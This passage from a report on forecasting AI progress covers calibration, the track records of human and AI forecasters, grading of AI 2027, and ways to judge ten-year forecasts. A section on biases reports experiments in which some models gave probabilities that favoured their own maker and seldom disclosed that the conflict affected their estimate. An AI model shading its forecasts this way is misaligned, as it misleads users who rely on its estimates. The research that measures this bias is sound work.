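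The forecaster described at the start said 80% on 20 questions, of which 16 resolved yes, and 5% on another 80, of which 4 resolved yes. The base rate is 20%, so the uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Separation is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.2)² = 0.09. Calibration error is zero, so the Brier score is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. The table shows the results if the forecaster sorts the questions equally well but states different numbers.

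| | Says on the likely 20 | Says on the unlikely 80 | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80% | 5% | 0 | 0.070 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 0% | 0.0065 | 0.0765 |
| Too close to 50% | 65% | 20% | 0.0225 | 0.0925 |

A forecaster can beat most of the field in ordinary contests and still give a 20% chance to events that happen 5% of the time. Anyone using that forecast to decide whether to prepare for a disaster would think the disaster four times as likely as it is. So even if a system matches superforecasters on the Brier score, the events it gives a 20% chance may not happen 20% of the time.

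Neither contest includes calibration in its headline results, and the other evidence on whether current systems are overconfident or underconfident is mixed. The small forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied was overconfident, and so was the Qwen model that rated events as nearly certain when they happened half the time. De Neufville, who follows recent systems closely, says they are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

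Combined forecasts seem more likely to err towards 50%, so developers use Platt scaling to push them towards 0% or 100%. In the *Financial Times* comparison, superforecasters put the probability of the September 2025 interest-rate cut at 100%, while the AI's forecast fell below 90% before catching up. The cut happened, but one correct forecast at 100% is little evidence of good calibration, and a forecaster who often gives 100% will eventually be badly wrong.

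FutureEval's spring results are also consistent with the bot team being cautious. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the Pros typically say 95% where the bots say 90%, the bots score about 5 points less than the Pros each time the event happens and about 69 points more each time it doesn't. If such events happen 93% of the time, the Pros do better on 93% of the questions, but the teams finish almost level. Metaculus didn't test this explanation, and the bots' better results on numerical questions may account for some of the pattern.

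A calibration curve would show whether events happen as often as a model predicts, but it takes many questions. To learn whether events given 70% happen 70% of the time, to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 81 questions at that level. The 99 shared questions of a FutureEval season, spread evenly over ten levels, provide only about ten each, which widens the margin of error at 70% to about 28 points. ForecastBench has enough questions for a useful curve, at least over its usual horizons. Testing the low probabilities that matter most for disasters takes many more questions, because a forecaster who says 1% has to be tested on hundreds of events before even a few of them should happen.

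## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections, wars and economic statistics. Their record on AI is much worse, and most of their errors have been underestimates of how fast AI would improve. The leading language model systems have so far only matched superforecasters, which is a low standard for forecasting AI in 2036.

### The 2022 tournament

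In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. Thirty-eight of the questions had resolved by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four results in AI.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
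|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over all the resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. They overestimated progress in some technologies. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about thirty times the true amount. The experts were even more optimistic on both.

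Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that the median beat the trend formula.

### Forecasts made since 2025

Most later forecasters still underestimated AI progress, even though they had seen what ChatGPT and its successors could do. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so some of the forecasts were Todd's own.

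| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (extremely hard problems with checkable answers) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
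| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected better AI performance on both benchmarks than most of the panel did, so the typical panelist's forecasts were off by more than the table shows.

The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

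Ajeya Cotra, who had come third among 421 entrants in a survey on AI progress in 2025, also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours at 50% success, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra guessed higher in case progress had sped up, and gave a 20% chance of a figure above 40 or so. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised the year-end forecast to over 100 hours.

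Cotra's revision is itself a forecast, and it may never be possible to check it properly. METR, where Cotra now works, had only 19 tasks that take a person more than eight hours, so its estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra doubts that METR can build enough longer tasks to measure the best models at the end of the year.

### Mathematics

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem with the standing of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. Todd himself gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

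In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved an important open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Hardly anybody had expected this. One exception was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

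A single result can't show that 5% was a bad forecast, but a "yes" would give the forecasters a poor Brier score of 0.90. They also had much better evidence than the researchers of 2024, and a deadline only months away. Todd attributes the 7% to a common assumption that having new ideas would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, but the gap turned out to be small.

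### Forecasters who were close or too fast

The AI Digest survey, in which Cotra came third, had a better result. The AI Digest, a website about AI, recruited the 421 forecasters mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

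| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
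| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with two almost exact and one too high. The other forecasts were less accurate. The forecasters expected half the actual revenue and about three times the actual level of public concern. OpenAI also raised its rating of the danger from biological, chemical and nuclear misuse to "high", which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

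These people forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Todd, who expected more than most of LEAP, forecast 32% for the end of 2026. So forecasts about AI depend heavily on who makes them, even among forecasters with good records. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* (2023) had already noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety was relatively bullish about AI, while the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute selected for its existential-risk study were more bearish.

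Company leaders have usually predicted faster progress than occurred. By September 2026, the website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent public predictions and found four too bold, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate may not be representative of AI forecasts in general. Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

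### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation is a rough example of how to compare real progress with the scenario's pace. It was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, companies like OpenAI are worth $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI's real valuation was $500 billion in October, six months after publication, so it grew at about 2/6, or a third, of the scenario's pace.

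Other measures came closer to the *AI 2027* scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. METR's time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

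In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, which they considered a worse indicator. New data had raised their preferred figure to about 75% by July, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, which gave them a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

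Their verdict changed again in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. If METR's estimate is right, which is uncertain because it covers only one company and has a wide range, then even a scenario that many readers found absurdly fast had this speed-up happening too late.

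Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the "Automated Coder" moved about two years earlier during 2026, a large shift for an event initially forecast to be less than four years away. The Automated Coder is the stage at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. His median was late 2029 at the start of the year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027.

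Politics has been harder to foresee than technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would become agents and how large the biggest training run of 2024 would be. But the internet didn't split into separate ideological networks, and AI propaganda surged less than he expected. *AI 2027* follows the same pattern. In its scenario, China has centralised its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Nardo points out that nobody can answer questions about treaties or a popular backlash by extending a line on a graph, and a ten-year scenario involves many such questions.

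### Benchmarks, work and the economy

AI can change working life slowly even if its benchmark scores exceed every forecast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on tasks inside their own companies. METR hasn't tested every model, so Naam estimates the missing horizons from a general capability index.

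At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found for the same models in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* curve was too high by a factor of more than 110 for both companies. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours. According to Naam, that is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The gap widened between June and October.

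Naam acknowledges that the index may be a poor guide to time horizons, that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead of the other two, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal at an 80% threshold, because if a quarter of the tasks of a certain length can't be done as written, even a perfect model fails the test at that length.

None of this changes the fact that the LEAP panelists guessed too low, since they were asked to forecast METR's benchmark itself. But it does mean that "an 80% time horizon of one working week" and "AI does a week's work without help" are different nodes, and that the second could come years after the first.

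Forecasts about the wider economy have been much more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on "pretty much as normal for a while". Such forecasts are easy to get right, because GDP and employment usually change slowly, and the no-change formula does well on them too. Still, a forecaster who had foreseen AI's progress in mathematics and concluded that mass unemployment would follow within the year would have been wrong.

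This is consistent with the two companies' revenue of $100 billion a year, which is far above the forecasts but only about a third of one percent of American GDP.

### Why so many forecasts were too slow

According to Alexander, some experts don't think the underestimates need a special explanation. There are at least four possible explanations, and they would affect a forecast of 2036 differently.

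One explanation for inaccurate forecasts of AI progress is that good forecasters habitually start from a base rate and expect the status quo to last, which works for wars and elections but fails for a quantity that doubles several times a year. The tournament results fit this explanation, since extrapolating the trend would have been more accurate than most participants' forecasts.

However, continuing the trend wasn't always enough. Cotra continued it and added a margin. Todd remembers being unsure in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, and often forecasting halfway between the old trend and the new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that extending a combined score for AI capability from September 2024 would have produced a forecast only slightly too low. That date was deliberately unfavourable, because models that reason at length appeared just afterwards.

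A small error in the estimated speed of a trend matters little over one year but can make a ten-year forecast badly wrong. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from 5.5 months to 4. After one year, the faster trend gives a horizon 1.8 times as long as the slower one. After ten years, the ratio is 2^(120/4 − 120/5.5), or about 290. Nobody expects either trend to continue unchanged until 2036, which is another reason not to extrapolate that far.

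Forecasters may also have read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. Todd admits he did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose each new generation of models triples the odds of solving a problem, starting from a score of 2%. The scores then run 2%, 6%, 16%, 36%, 62%, 83%, 94%. Someone who saw only the first two scores and added four points per generation would forecast 26% for the last. FrontierMath scores followed a similar pattern, rising from 2% to 94% in under two years. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since.

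Forecasters who know about the curve can still be wrong. Some of the AI Digest's respondents argued that SWE-Bench Verified was on the steep part of its curve and would soon be nearly solved. They predicted a score close to 90%, but the actual score was 81%.

Forecasters may also have made a single mistake that affected their forecasts on many benchmarks. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four at 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If one burst of progress was enough to bring about all of them, the chance of the whole set could be as high as the lowest of the four probabilities, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. This explanation excuses much of the error in the 2022 forecasts. It is less convincing for the whole record, because forecasts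 were still missing in 2025 and 2026, after forecasters had seen the earlier misses and had a chance to adjust.

Lastly, the scoring is biased. A forecast for December 2026 can be proved too low as soon as AI passes it, but can't be proved too high until December, so misses counted in October will be mostly underestimates. Todd's own forecast that the leading AI companies would have revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which Todd thinks may be too high, was still open at the time. Questions about when AI will do something have the same bias, since they resolve early only when progress is fast. This affects the LEAP results and the Olympiad question, but not benchmark forecasts whose fixed dates have passed.

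A forecaster who believes the first or second explanation should move all capability forecasts upwards. One who believes the third has little to correct, because the next surprise could as easily be a slowdown. The repeated misses justify some upward adjustment to capability forecasts for the next year or two, but give much less support for a similar adjustment to forecasts about jobs, growth or politics.

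### Language models' forecasts about AI

Very few of language models' forecasts of AI progress have been scored, and none of those were ten-year forecasts. In the clearest case, AI systems and top human forecasters both gave a 5% chance of a Millennium problem being solved, shortly before OpenAI announced a solution. This is a single event, but it suggests that the systems underestimate the same kinds of progress as humans.

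Language models know a good deal about existing AI systems. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) describes an entry to a contest in predicting which benchmark questions an AI system will get right. The entry asks a language model for the predictions. The paper reports that models put 77% to 80% of pairs of systems in the right order on a benchmark. They did less well with systems released after their training text ended, but still better than ranking the systems by release date. These results show knowledge of the field more than foresight, because every system in the test already existed.

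The closest large test of forecasting covers science in general. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions for six models. The models were often good at choosing the method behind an advance from four options, and GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time. But when asked whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, none got more than 53% right, and answering "no" every time would have scored 57%.

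The models also dated the advances too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36 for the older GPT-4o. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted that a finding about opioid drugs would appear in November 2029, but it appeared in December 2025. The model had called the finding unlikely by that date because of the low base rate for such a specific claim.

The forecast dates look late partly because Wu and colleagues could ask for dates only for advances that had already happened. Suppose a third of similar advances arrive in 2025, a third in 2027 and a third in 2029, and a model reasonably forecasts 2027 for all of them. A test that ends in early 2026 includes only the 2025 advances, so every forecast looks two years late. This problem doesn't affect the poor yes-or-no results, since many of those questions described advances that never happened.

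### Biases for and against AI

When a language model forecasts AI progress, it is forecasting the prospects of its own industry and sometimes of the company that made it. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether this affects the probabilities models give. They asked six models for the chance that "the AI bubble" would pop within five years, in prompts where the user mentioned a possible investment in one of six companies. In a second test, the user quoted a post by Gary Marcus that criticised language models and tagged one of the companies, then asked for the chance that anyone would build artificial general intelligence from language models by 2035. The company named should make no difference to either answer. Each model answered every version of each question 1,000 times, in three wordings.

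| Model | Change in the chance that the bubble pops when the user names the model's own maker |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | about 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 points |

On the 2035 question, Claude Opus 4.7's probability was about 3 percentage points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, and Gemini's was about 4 points lower when the post tagged Google. In the bubble test, the Claude models' answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely stated that it had changed the estimate. Their answers to the 2035 question mostly didn't mention the conflict.

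These shifts are small compared with the disagreements among human forecasters, and they are easy to avoid by leaving company names out of the prompt. When a node has to name a company, the forecaster can query models from several makers. The experiment can't detect a bias that is present whichever company the user names, such as a general tendency to give answers favorable to the AI industry.

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models for a bias in favor of AI. They had the models estimate American salaries and compared the answers with official records. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to one that mentioned AI raised the estimate by about 10%, although the real difference between the matched jobs was under 3%. The models also overestimated how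 many students complete AI courses, by about 28% more than for similar computing courses. All 11 erred in the same direction on both tasks.

Salaries and student numbers aren't forecasts of progress, and the models answered without search and with little or no reasoning. Still, a model that overstates AI's present importance might give too high a probability to heavy use of AI in 2036, while a tendency to date advances too late would lead it to underestimate what AI will be able to do. A single correction to the whole tree would fix one of these errors and worsen the other.

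A model may also repeat the beliefs of experts in its training text. Earlier models did something similar with market prices, which GPT-4.5 copied almost exactly. If a model has read that the median researcher expects AI to solve a famous problem in 2054, its answer of 2050 may involve no independent judgement and will repeat the researchers' mistake. A forecaster can check for this by asking the same question in separate sessions, with no survey in the prompt, with the real survey, and with a copy in which the median is 15 years earlier. If the altered copy moves the answer earlier by most of those 15 years, the model is repeating the survey, and averaging its forecast with the experts' would count the same opinion twice.

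## Judging forecasts that will not resolve for ten years

The contests and track records described so far test forecasts over at most a few years. Philip Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was "no evidence" that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the "excruciatingly obvious". He has since published some evidence that people can, at least on a few kinds of question, but it concerns things that change much more slowly than AI.

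### People's record over ten years and more

Muehlhauser (2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*) looked for studies that had checked large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new one. He learned little from any of them. Many old forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have a million inhabitants by 2000, which was hard to check because the available sources had figures only for other years.

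Muehlhauser also found that few forecasters had given probabilities and that most studies had no simple baseline, such as continuing the trend, to compare the forecasts with. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises had later checked the forecasts. People recording a model's forecasts for 2036 can avoid most of these problems by writing down the resolution criteria, the probabilities and a simple baseline now.

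The best evidence is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change or regions secede in 40 cases. The table shows the Brier scores.

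| | Base rate every time | "No change" every time | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

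The base rate in the first column is how often the events happened in each period. Nobody could have known it in 1988 or 1997, so beating it is a real achievement. At ten years, the nuclear experts had given an average probability of 62% to the events that happened and 4% to those that didn't. Experts on borders did no better than non-experts.

A ten-year score of 0.03 can't be compared with the 0.097 that superforecasters get on ForecastBench, because scores depend on the questions as well as on the forecaster's skill. When only 10% of events happen, someone who always answers 10% scores 0.09. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 rare events. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses scores about 0.125, which is worse than the 0.10 or so scored by one who does modestly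 better on the coin tosses but has no skill on the rare events.

A more useful measure is how much of the base rate's error a forecaster removes. On the rounded figures above, the nuclear experts removed about two-thirds of it at ten years and half at 25 years. On borders, both groups removed about a third at ten years and an eighth at 25.

Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They looked for changes that happen in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years and for which the likely candidates were known. Only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, and Pakistan's 1998 tests followed India's. However, the forecasters had only about a minute per country and had to round every answer to the nearest 10%, so they might have done better under better conditions. The study shows that some ten-year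 forecasts can beat a base rate, but AI is changing quickly, and the changes are not limited to a list of known candidates.

Forecasters in the study also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period grew longer. If an event has a 20% chance in each five-year period, its chance over ten years is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. It is easy to look for this mistake in a model by asking about both 2031 and 2036 and checking whether the second answer allows for the extra five years, though the risk from AI may not be constant.

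### How models' accuracy changes with the horizon

Language models also get less accurate as the horizon lengthens. In the June 2026 study using Freeciv, Lee and colleagues averaged nine models' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions. The average rose from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, which is worse than the 0.25 the models would have scored by answering 50% every time. Accuracy didn't fall steadily, since the worst average, 0.287, came at the fifth of the seven horizons.

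The longest horizon in the published tests on real data is four years. *Is Capability a Liability?* gave 30 models monthly consumer prices from 12 episodes of hyperinflation and asked for forecasts 12 to 48 months ahead. It also gave them house prices from 19 American cities up to December 2005 and asked for forecasts over the next 36 months. More capable models were less accurate, with a correlation between general capability and accuracy of −0.59 for hyperinflation and −0.67 for house prices.

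More capable models were better at recognising exponential growth and extended it further. Their low estimates hardly changed, but their high estimates rose with the trend and ended up far above the outcome when the trend broke. On artificial data that grew in a straight line before falling, the more capable models did better. So the errors came from exponential growth followed by a break, rather than from breaks in general.

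Acknowledging that a trend might end did little to help one forecast. In its forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize" but still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

The researchers picked the price data because the trends broke, so the results don't show how often models make this mistake. They also had the models reason very little, and mostly gave them numbers without saying what they measured. Telling the models what the data was removed the problem for COVID-19 cases and reduced it for house prices, but made no difference for hyperinflation.

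AI companies' revenue and computing power have also been growing exponentially, and either trend could end before 2036. Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, but a model that extends today's growth for ten years could produce forecasts that are far too high. Yes-or-no questions may hide this error. In the Freeciv games, more capable models scored better on yes-or-no questions even though their long-range estimates of quantities were worse. A forecaster should therefore ask the model for a range of values as well as the probability of passing a threshold.

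Two studies found that language models do better relative to prediction markets when a market is new than when it is about to close. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared forecasts from ten models with web search against market prices at five points in each market's life. Four models beat the price just after the market opened, but just before it closed, every model's Brier score was at least 1.7 times the market's. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with markets pulling ahead as traders react to late news. Because the models' early advantage is relative to the market, and probably reflects how few people trade when a market is new, it doesn't show that models predict the distant future better than the near future.

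### What the outcomes in 2036 can show

Even after ten years, there will be too few outcomes to establish whether a model was calibrated on AI. By the earlier calculation, checking a 70% forecast to within ten points takes about 81 questions. If events forecast at 70% really have an 80% chance, the ten-point gap equals two standard errors at 64 independent questions, since 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 64) = 0.1. But with 64 questions, the observed share will be below 80% about half the time, so the observed gap could easily be less than two standard errors.

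Sixty-four questions about AI aren't 64 independent tests. Faster chips or better training methods would affect capabilities, revenue, jobs and regulation together. The earlier formula for averaging correlated runs of a model implies that if every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones.

| Correlation between outcomes | 64 questions are worth | 1,000 questions are worth |
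|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the outcomes of any two questions have correlation *r*, then no number of questions can provide more information than 1/*r* independent ones. Matching 64 independent questions would require a correlation below 1/64, or about 1.6%. Nobody knows the true correlation, and it will differ between pairs of questions, but AI outcomes are surely more closely related than that.

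Scenario trees are even harder to judge, because most of their probabilities are never tested. A tree of three yes-or-no questions contains seven probabilities, but the outcomes can test only the three on the path that actually occurs.

The outcome will still provide some evidence about which of two forecasts to prefer. If one model gave 35% to the branch that happened and another gave it 10%, the evidence favours the first by 3.5 to 1. Someone who had trusted both equally should then place about 78% of their trust in the first model's forecast.

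A rare disaster can reverse which group of forecasters scores better. In 1997, the experts in Tetlock and colleagues' study gave nuclear war within ten years an average chance of 5%, compared with 13% from the non-experts. No war happened, so the experts scored better. If there had been one by 2007, their average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the non-experts (lower is better). The absence of war doesn't show who judged the risk correctly. Even if the true risk had been 5% every year, there would have been a 28% chance of no war in 25 years.

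### Near-term indicators

The most obvious alternative to waiting is to score the same model on AI questions that resolve in one to four years. This tests whether its forecasts reflect current developments and can expose a bad assumption early. If its forecast of data-centre construction in 2028 is badly wrong, its forecasts for 2036 that depend on that construction are probably wrong too.

The people or models with the best short-range scores may not have the best long-range views. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions from its 2022 tournament with their estimates of various dangers by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Short-range accuracy therefore gave no reason to prefer either the worried forecasters or the calm ones. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and should show whether accuracy over five to eight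 years is more informative.

Short-range scoring can even reward bad forecasting. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who correctly says 2%. There is an 82% chance that it won't happen within ten years, in which case the wrong forecaster will look better the whole time.

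An indicator also has to be relevant to the long-range question, and good ones are hard to find. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for indicators with the help of two groups who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven "concerned" experts started with a median probability of 25%, and the eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, started with a median of 0.10%. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, talked and looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

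The final medians were 20% and 0.12%. This wasn't for lack of understanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

One of the best questions for narrowing disagreement was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

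The gap hardly closes because an answer that changes one side's estimate may barely change the other's. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question for a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%. It has a 20% chance of resolving "yes", which would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.4%, while a "no" would lower it to 0.4%. Even a "yes" leaves the sceptic far below the concerned group's 20%. The sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of danger, such as AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research.

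Both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. They differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Many commonly tracked measures, including near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, were poor indicators for this dispute. They may work better for questions about 2036, which are nearer and less extreme. Before relying on any of these measures, a forecaster can have the model estimate its value of information, the quantity used earlier to choose nodes for a tree.

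### Asking forecasters to predict one another

Another substitute scores long-range forecasts immediately, without using the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divided skilled forecasters into two teams that couldn't communicate. Each person predicted the other team's median forecast and earned more money the closer they got. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and report honestly, their best strategy is to work out the most accurate answer they can.

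Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could also do well by all being lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. Each can answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize if all three agree. If each expects the others to answer zero, nobody gains by answering differently. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one person whom the others know to be conscientious, so that the others have to do the work to match that person's answer.

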